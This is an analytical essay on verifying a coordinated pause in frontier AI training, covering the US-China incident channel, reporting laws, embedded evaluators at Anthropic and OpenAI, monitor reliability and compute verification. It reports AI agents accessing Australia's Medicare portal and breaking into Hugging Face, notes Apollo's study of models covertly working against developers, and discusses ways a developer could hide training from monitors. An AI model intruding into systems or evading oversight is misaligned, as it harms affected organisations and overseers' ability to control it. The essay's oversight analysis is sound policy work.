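The US and China held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. They published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

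| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They agreed "on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

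The two texts match closely enough to show that both governments accepted the idea of a channel, and together they are better evidence than a statement from one side. The difference between "SI" and "AI" is probably harmless, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the same technology. But the label could matter if the channel had a written threshold for reporting incidents. An official in Washington might think that a fault in an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident", while an official in Beijing expected to hear about it.

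In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the US, described the channel as something the countries were still setting up. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what the recipient of an alert should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, which is roughly what happened to the Russian radar crew.

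Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The clearest result on AI concerned weapons rather than the channel. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

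It's hard to tell what China accepted. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Americans haven't explained how much human involvement is enough. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or has to confirm each strike. Bessent gave two versions in one interview, "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Xi may well have agreed to one of them, but Bessent's account doesn't establish which. The September announcement was also vague, but both sides had written it down.

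Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the summit that the two sides would work out the details of the channel in the coming days. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date for the next round of the dialogue. Neither government seems to have announced what that round produced. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

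### What the channel would need

AI companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the information that the channel would carry. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, consider this the most urgent problem. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report AI safety incidents, and two bills that would have required it have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord doesn't require such reports either. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing a way for companies to report breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulator and can't make them use it.

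China's government, by contrast, has wide powers over technology companies, but it divides AI supervision among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the people with the most expertise work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models. Officials in Beijing might therefore receive an American alert quickly but then need time to work out who could understand it.

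Lee and Hedlin want the US to require testing of advanced models and to have an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. They suggest that China's Cyberspace Administration define how companies report incidents and that technical bodies there develop the tests. They call the channel a small step and expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, puts more weight on practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before they face an emergency. They also note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. The institute's CATALINK project is for a resilient global communications system that leaders could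 use to prevent a conflict or keep one from escalating.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest copying the military talks on safety at sea. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. The record partly supports this. Officers from both countries held the maritime talks in Shanghai during the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. But the same maritime talks stopped for twenty months over Taiwan. Regular talks help people find the right counterpart and understand each other's terms, but they don't oblige either side to answer a call.

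For a joint pause, a channel like this could carry one government's acceptance to the other, but only if both had agreed to use it for that. An officer whose job is to receive alerts has no authority to accept anything. The governments could start with easier steps, such as a daily test message and an agreed time for replying. These would show whether the channel worked without either side admitting to an incident.

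### When a company has to tell a government

Some American states and the European Union have begun to require reports, so Lee and Hedlin's point about missing information applies less to them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act has one rule for the most capable general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

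| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | New York State |
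| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models) | In force since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice suggests two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | 15 days, or less for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A national authority |

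These deadlines bind the sender, and none of the four rules expressly requires the authority to acknowledge the report. California's emergency office must set up a way to submit reports and must review those developers send, but it doesn't have to reply. Under Article 73, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. This is stronger than an acknowledgement in one way, because somebody has to read the report first. But the company might not hear about those measures if they don't involve it.

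A reply rule would be easy to write because the EU already has one for cybersecurity. Under the NIS2 Directive, an organisation such as a power company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The authority must then give initial feedback without undue delay, and within 24 hours if possible. An organisation that hears nothing for a day knows that it should call the authority.

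### The Medicare notice

OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare portal shows how much of a delay such rules would remove. OpenAI has stated that it found no evidence that its agent had accessed individual patients' records. By the Australian prime minister's count, the company took 84 days to email Services Australia, and the later delays were much shorter:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
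| From the breach to OpenAI's email | 84 days |
| From the email to the security team seeing it | 1.5 days |
| From the security team to the prime minister's office | About 7.5 days |

The unread inbox accounts for less than 2% of the 93 days, though it got most of the attention. About 90% passed before there was any message to receive. Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI discovered what its agent had done, and the deadlines in the American laws start only when a company discovers or identifies an incident.

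SB 53 probably wouldn't have shortened the wait. Under the law, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a lawyer might argue that the incident was reportable on those grounds. Even then, the report would have gone to California, which may share such reports with the federal government. The law doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign agency that a model has entered its system.

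A reply rule like the one for cybersecurity would have helped a little with the second stage. If OpenAI had expected an answer within 24 hours, it could have phoned when none came. That would have saved at most eleven and a half hours, because the security team saw the email that long after the deadline anyway.

The third stage is closer to what went wrong in Russia in 1995. The security team had the message and could have truthfully acknowledged it while the people responsible for the government's response knew nothing about it. The 1963 hotline agreement dealt with this problem by making each government responsible for getting messages to its leader promptly. An incident-reporting law could similarly require two replies, one from the office that receives the report and another, by a fixed time, from a named official with authority to respond.

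## What can independent monitors confirm?

A reply from a named official at developer B shows that B received the message, but developer A would still have only B's word that B had told its staff about a pause and stopped its training runs. A monitor working inside B could check both. An outside team started working inside Anthropic in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later.

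A monitor at B could tell A three useful things, and each requires different access:

| What the monitor reports | Access it needs | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment reached the people who run training | Private conversations with those people, or their internal messages | B has a training team that the monitor doesn't know about |
| B accepted these terms | The signed text, the officer who signed it, and B's instructions to its staff | B's managers and A read the same words differently |
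| B is now acting on the terms | Current records of what B's chips are doing, and a way to check them | B is training at a site the monitor can't see |

B can prove that it accepted a text by signing it, so A needs a monitor mainly to learn how B understands that text. If B's chief executive signs a promise to stop all runs but her instructions to engineers let current runs finish, a monitor who reads the instructions can point out the conflict before the promise takes effect.

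The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have a different job, assessing the risks of the companies' models. But the terms they work under are the best evidence so far of how much access a developer will give outsiders after publicly promising a lot.

### Anthropic's terms

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Working out the details took weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access.

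The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on misalignment risks.

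Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Withholding the architecture would hardly matter for a pause, since a monitor can see that training has stopped without knowing how the model is built. Withholding legal advice could matter more, because if B's lawyers had advised that its largest run fell outside the agreed text, the monitor might never see that advice.

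METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. A rival told only that Anthropic had "independent evaluators" wouldn't know which of these arrangements applied.

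### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length. Apollo's task is to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess four claims:

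1. Training didn't give the models an incentive to do this.
2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date in the reported terms | Four months |
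| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Information relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
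| Redaction | Narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages it | OpenAI selects which employees; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publishing what employees said | No special rule in the reported terms | Only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

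The last row matters most for confirming that a commitment reached the people who run training. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI told Apollo that nobody had informed her team of a pause. Apollo couldn't publish this on her word alone. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. A rival would then know that information was missing but might not know what it was.

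An engineer might also have trouble telling Apollo about a hidden training run. If Apollo is contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the employee, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The engineer would probably give up at that point.

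METR's work at OpenAI comes closer to observing conduct. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will have access to saved versions of the model and to monitoring records. It could presumably tell if the run stopped, but the access agreed for this first phase doesn't cover OpenAI's other runs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI, in a footnote, called the scope "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

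The other two agreements would be less useful for confirming a pause. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, working with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor training runs, so it might notice if one stopped. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

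### Did Altman accept what Amodei proposed?

Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but he says the terms don't meet Altman's September pledge. He thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, under which companies promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. OpenAI linked the agreements to the Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from it. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot leads to something better.

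In a story by the US radio network NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack would be one of the easiest places to check whether news of a pause had reached the engineers.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, responded to such criticism by saying the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

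OpenAI has a point about standards, since nobody had defined "employee-like" and METR's access at Anthropic also has exceptions. But the restrictions on whom Apollo can talk to seem too large to be explained by a vague phrase. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have accepted the same words in September but intended, or at least ended up with, quite different terms. A rival that had taken Altman's reply as acceptance of Amodei's proposal would have had to wait two months to learn that the terms differed.

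The misunderstanding did little harm, because Anthropic could give METR access regardless of what OpenAI did. If the commitment had been to pause training, Anthropic might have stopped training for those two months.

Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. Korbak knows from experience what outside investigators need, but as a dismissed employee he may also have a grievance. The published terms are better evidence than his account of OpenAI's motives, and they support his view that the access is more limited than an employee's.

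### Can a company choose its own monitor?

Both companies choose their evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. Apollo's project ends after four months, so any extension will depend on OpenAI, which will by then have seen what Apollo has written. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

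Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another concern. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also reports that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests it values its independence to some extent.

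METR carried out its recent evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, without pay, but social ties are harder to avoid. Few people have the skills to do this work, so evaluators often know the people they assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues probably makes the team better informed, but it may also make it harder for them to accuse people they know socially.

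The companies have also had a say in what evaluators publish. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that it needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to review and approve its post about the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, but METR approved the final text.

METR doesn't always defer to the companies it evaluates, though. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the argument and the survey behind it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it works with and that the company may tolerate it. It is weaker evidence that METR would catch a company hiding something, because finding a bad argument in a report doesn't require access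 to the company's secrets. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR cautioned that its methods wouldn't be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

### Why a rival may discount the report

Rivals have more reason to worry about such weaknesses than the public does, because they would be the ones pausing alone. Say A is 50% sure that B will pause. On the effective date, B's monitor reports that B has paused. Let f be the chance that the monitor would report this even if B were still training. If the monitor always confirms a genuine pause, the report raises A's confidence to

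0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5f) = 1/(1 + f).

To reach the 80% that A needs in the example, f can be at most 25%.

An honest monitor can still have a high f, because it may have access to only one of B's runs or lack the time to check the rest. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Checking whether a known run has stopped is a far smaller job than that investigation, but checking that no other run has started might be just as large.

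More monitors help if their mistakes are independent. The table shows A's confidence when every monitor reports that B has paused:

| Chance that each would wrongly confirm a pause | One monitor | Two monitors | Three monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

Two mediocre monitors can therefore be as good as one decent monitor. But if all three rely on the same records from B, one set of false records will mislead them all, and A's confidence stays in the first column. OpenAI's four evaluators work on different questions, so they can't simply check one another's answers either.

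A and B could instead appoint each other's monitors. The monitor A chose for B would have no reason to please B, and B couldn't replace it for being too strict. Similarly, under the New START arms control treaty, the United States and Russia could each send their own inspectors to the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year.

The drawback is that B would be letting someone chosen by a competitor see its most valuable secrets. B would probably restrict access, which would raise f again. A's monitor might also falsely report a violation, giving A an excuse to resume training. A panel could reduce both problems, with one member chosen by A, one by B and one by both. If A accepted what any two members reported, no single member could fake or block a confirmation. If f were 25% for each member and their mistakes were independent, at least two would wrongly confirm a pause about 16% of the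 time, and a confirmation would raise A's confidence to about 86%.

METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to confirm a pause between them, but the companies would first have to agree on exactly what it could disclose. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic cannot share what it learns with other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR might only need to send both companies a single sentence at the same time, such as "both companies had stopped every covered run by noon", so neither would have to reveal anything about its models.

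### Watching the chips

A monitor can also look at what B's computers are doing, without relying on what anyone at B says. Three reports examine how this could work for international agreements, and much of it would apply to companies too:

- Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical methods aren't ready, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place.
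- Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheating.
- *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some would need only small changes to existing hardware, while more ambitious ones would need much more infrastructure.

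Showing that a pause has begun is easier than most of what these reports consider, because the monitor is looking for a large and sudden change at a known time. Several kinds of evidence could reveal it:

| Evidence | What it could show on the effective date | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A count of B's chips | The most training B could do | What the chips are doing, and any B hasn't declared |
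| A visit to a data centre | That the chips there are off, or on but not training | Other sites, and what happens after the visit |
| Power use | A sharp drop, if B switches its chips off | A switch from training to serving customers |
| Compute records | Which jobs stopped, and when | Jobs that B left out or mislabelled |

B will rarely switch its chips off during the pause, since it can still use them to serve customers. Power use may therefore barely change, so the monitor has to find out what the chips are doing.

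The chip count shows whether the compute records are complete. If B has 100,000 chips, they can do 2.4 million chip-hours of work a day. Suppose B's records account for 2.3 million, leaving 100,000 chip-hours a day unexplained. Whether this gap matters depends on the size of run that the pause forbids. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second (about 40% of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip), a forbidden run takes about 69 million chip-hours. B could finish one in 29 days with all its chips, but would need almost two years using only the unexplained hours. The monitor could therefore tolerate a gap of that size in a six-month pause.

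B could also label a training job as customer service. To catch this, the monitor could pick random stretches of B's records and have B rerun them to see whether the results match. If 5% of the stretches were false, a check of 60 would miss all the false ones only about 5% of the time. B might object that this would expose its models or its customers' data, so the reruns would have to be done on secure computers that neither the monitor nor a rival could copy from.

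Reinforcement learning makes the labels harder to check. Much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions. A monitor may need to see whether B uses the results to update the model, which requires more access than a power meter or a list of jobs provides.

Secret sites are the hardest problem. Power lines and cooling equipment make a large data centre difficult to hide, but B could rent chips from another company under a different name or spread them over several small sites. A monitor with good access could probably confirm that every large run at B's declared sites had stopped, but it couldn't rule out training elsewhere.

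Even this limited confirmation could replace some messages between A and B. If A's monitor can see that B's runs have stopped, A doesn't need another acknowledgement from B. The monitor's report could also go missing, but the monitor can check B's chips again the next day, so a lost report only causes a delay. The monitor still needs the agreed text to interpret what it sees, because the chips might have stopped for maintenance.

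The monitor can report a pause only after it has begun, so A and B must each still decide whether to stop before they know what the other will do. Monitoring helps by limiting how long a company might pause alone. Suppose A's loss of 4 from pausing alone builds up evenly over a 40-week pause, at 0.1 a week. If A gets a reliable report after one week and can restart at once, it risks losing only 0.1. By the earlier formula, A should then pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is at least 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If B could hide its training for ten weeks, A would risk losing 1, and that chance would need to be at least 50%.

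## What steps would a confirmed joint pause need?

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Coordinated Pausing*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal for a joint pause. A test result starts the pause instead of a date. *Response to Coordinated Pausing* sets out five steps:

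1. Developers or outside testers check a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons.
2. If the model has such a capability, it fails. Its developer stops training and deploying it for the time being, limits who can use similar models and puts off related research.
3. The other developers get notice of the failure and pause similar work.
4. During the pause, developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
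5. They resume work only once it meets adequate safety thresholds.

Most of the difficulty with receipt and acceptance comes at step 3. If A's model fails, A pauses immediately and alone until the others follow. Its notice has to reach someone at B who can stop a training run, and B then has to agree that its own work is similar enough to stop. *Response to Coordinated Pausing* says the lack of a measure of similarity is probably the largest obstacle apart from the tests themselves. Without one, B could join the scheme and still reject every notice in good faith.

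The proposal has four versions, which differ in what the developers accept beforehand:

| Version | What a developer accepts beforehand | What A still needs to find out after its model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing formal; the public puts pressure on it | Whether anyone else will pause |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | Whether B got the notice and thinks it applies |
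| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that all of them hire | Whether B's contract has the same terms, and whether the auditor has told B to pause |
| Legal requirement | Nothing, since the law binds it anyway | Whether B knows that the duty now applies |

Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor and the legal requirement. A shared auditor would know about every failure and could notify everyone in the same words. But *Response to Coordinated Pausing* argues that there would probably be several auditors, because auditing is profitable and developers would look for a lenient firm. Those auditors would then have to agree on terms with one another, just as the developers would have had to without them.

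### Prepare, vote, decide

Databases need joint action too. When a customer moves money between two banks, one database has to subtract the sum and the other has to add it, or neither should do anything. Designers often use two-phase commit, in which a coordinator collects votes and then announces a decision. With the regulator as coordinator and four developers, A, B, C and D, it would work like this:

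1. **Prepare.** The regulator sends everyone the text and asks whether they can pause.
2. **Vote.** Each developer answers yes or no. A developer that votes yes can no longer back out on its own.
3. **Decision.** If all four vote yes, the regulator tells them to pause. If anyone votes no or misses the deadline, it calls the pause off. It repeats the decision until everyone has acknowledged it.

Two-phase commit doesn't contradict the two generals' proof, because it relies on messages getting through eventually and sets no date for acting. It prevents the developers from acting on different decisions, but it may keep them waiting.

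Suppose a cyberattack silences the regulator just after the vote. A has voted yes. It can't assume the pause is off, because the regulator may already have told D to pause, and it can't start pausing, because C may have voted no. A can ask the others what they know:

- If one of them has heard the decision, A follows it.
- If one of them voted no, or hasn't voted and now won't, there can't have been a decision to pause, so they can all call it off.
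- If B and C voted yes and have heard nothing, and D doesn't answer, all three are stuck. D may have voted no, or it may be pausing on the regulator's orders.

A database can keep the affected records locked until a failed coordinator recovers, but a developer whose pause is due to take effect on 1 March has to either pause or continue that day, even if the coordinator is still down.

Three-phase commit adds a message between the vote and the decision. After four yes votes, the regulator tells everyone to get ready, and it gives the final order only when all four have acknowledged that message. If the regulator and D then stop responding, A, B and C can still decide. If any of them got the "get ready" message, everyone must have voted yes, so they can start the pause. If none of them did, the regulator can't have given the final order to anyone, so they can safely call the pause off.

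This works only if messages and replies arrive within a known time, so that silence means someone has failed. Suppose the "get ready" message reaches only A and B before a network fault cuts them off from everyone else. A and B conclude that the pause is on, while C and D conclude that it's off. Two developers then pause while two keep training, which in the example is worse than being stuck.

### One procedure for four developers

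The developers don't need a coordinator to announce the decision if they can all read the acceptances and the text specifies how many are needed. The illustrative procedure below combines parts of two-phase commit, contract signing, certificate logs and treaty practice. No group of developers has tried it.

1. **1 February: fixed text.** The regulator sends all four developers the same text. It defines the training runs that must stop and gives the effective date, the length of the pause, the rule for withdrawal and a threshold of three acceptances.
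2. **By 8 February: named officers.** Each developer names an officer who can accept, the key she will use and a phone number. She signs a receipt that contains the text's hash. The receipt doesn't commit her company to anything.
3. **By noon on 22 February: conditional acceptances.** A developer that agrees registers a signed and timestamped statement that it will pause if at least three developers accept. No entry means no. The registry sends each developer a receipt for its own entry, but only the regulator can see the others. Until noon, anyone can withdraw.
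4. **By noon on 24 February: checks and publication.** The regulator phones all four officers to confirm what each one signed. The registry then publishes the final list, with the signatures of three of its four witnesses. Any developer can count the names.
5. **By noon on 26 February: reading.** Every developer that accepted reads the list. The monitor then checks that its instructions to training staff match the text.
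6. **Noon on 1 March: effective date.** If the list has at least three names, those developers pause. The monitor reports to all of them every week. If a report shows that fewer than three have stopped, the others may resume at once.
7. **Withdrawal.** Once the registry has closed, a developer can leave only by giving seven days' notice in the registry. If fewer than three would remain, the pause ends for everyone when the notice expires.

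Hiding the entries until 24 February keeps a developer from waiting to see how its rivals answer. It also closes a loophole in the phone calls. If C could see the list first, it could get out of an acceptance it regretted by claiming that someone had stolen its key.

The regulator can still stop the process by failing to finish its calls. The registry would then publish nothing, and if there is no list by noon on 1 March, every acceptance lapses. The developers would lose the pause, but none would be left pausing alone. They no longer need the regulator once the registry has published the list.

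| Failure | What the parties see | What they do | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost acceptance:** B's entry never arrives | B gets no receipt, and the regulator sees no entry | B sends it again, or gives the regulator the timestamped copy during the call | Nobody pauses alone, but the pause fails if B's was the third acceptance |
| **Late publication:** the list comes out on 27 February | Nobody sees a list on 24 February | Everyone moves the effective date back three days, to 4 March, using the date in the witnesses' signatures | A developer that overlooks the change and pauses on 1 March |
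| **Registry outage:** A can't open the list | A sees an error, while the others see the list | A gets a signed copy from a witness or the regulator | The others, if A still has no copy on 1 March and keeps training |
| **False acceptance:** a thief signs as C | The regulator sees a valid signature, but C's officer says she didn't sign | The regulator marks the entry void before publication | The others, if the thief can also answer the officer's phone |
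| **Withdrawal after the threshold:** D gives notice on 25 February, leaving two | Everyone sees D's notice in the registry | All three pause on 1 March and can resume on 4 March | The others, if D ignores the notice period |

A three-day pause is useful even when it is bound to fail, because the notice period gives every developer time to learn that D has withdrawn. If D's notice cancelled the pause immediately, a developer that had read the list before D withdrew might not look again and could pause alone.

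In the remaining bad cases, the monitor's weekly reports limit how long a developer pauses alone, if the monitor has enough access to notice that a rival is still training.

### A high threshold or small steps

The threshold comes from assurance contracts, which bind each signer only if enough others sign too. In crowdfunding, for example, backers often pay nothing unless the project reaches its target.

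A joint pause is more likely to take effect if fewer developers have to accept it. If each of four developers has an independent 80% chance of accepting, there is a 41% chance that all four accept and an 82% chance that at least three do.

A lower threshold also makes staying out more attractive. Suppose that training while the others pause is worth 2 to D, and a joint pause is worth 1. With a threshold of three, D would refuse and hope that the others went ahead. With a threshold of four, refusing would cancel the pause and leave D with 0, so D does better by accepting. The higher threshold therefore suits a group in which some members have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. But D must also expect the others to catch it if it accepts and keeps training, since otherwise it would do that.

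Small reciprocal steps instead reduce the loss from acting alone. Suppose A and B divide their pause into ten equal steps, perhaps by shutting down a tenth of their training at a time, and take each step only after the monitor confirms that both took the previous one. If B fails to take a step, A loses 0.4 rather than 4, while the whole pause would still gain A 1. If B will take either every step or none, starting is worthwhile for A if it is at least about 29% sure (0.4/1.4) that B will take them all, compared with 80% for a pause that starts all at once.

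The required confidence rises as the remaining gain shrinks. Before the last step, A can gain only 0.1 more, so it needs to be 80% sure (0.4/0.5). But by then it has seen B keep its word nine times.

Two companies with D's payoffs would have a harder time cooperating. At each step, training while the other pauses is worth 0.2, and pausing together is worth 0.1. Both would cheat at the tenth and last step, because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Knowing this, they would have no reason to keep their word at the ninth, and so on back to the first. They can avoid this by not fixing a last step. If there is always at least a 50% chance of another step, continuing to cooperate is worth at least 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is as much as cheating once.

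Pausing in steps takes longer than pausing all at once, and each step may not bring a proportional share of the benefit. For example, stopping a tenth of all training might do almost nothing for safety. A threshold therefore seems better for starting a pause among several developers, while small steps seem better for two rivals that don't yet trust each other. The procedure above uses both to some extent, since it starts with a threshold and continues from one weekly report to the next.

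### What competition law allows

A registry of signed acceptances would also be good evidence in an antitrust case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts treat some agreements, including ordinary agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing products. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as commitment, notice and verification, also prove there was an agreement.

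Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a developer's lawyers would have to weigh that chance of leniency against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

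Exchanging conditional commitments could itself violate antitrust law. The US Justice Department has argued that sharing information can violate Section 1 even if companies don't agree on prices and share only aggregated data, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). It isn't clear that courts would apply this argument to safety pledges, but a registry that published only the number of acceptances might still be unlawful.

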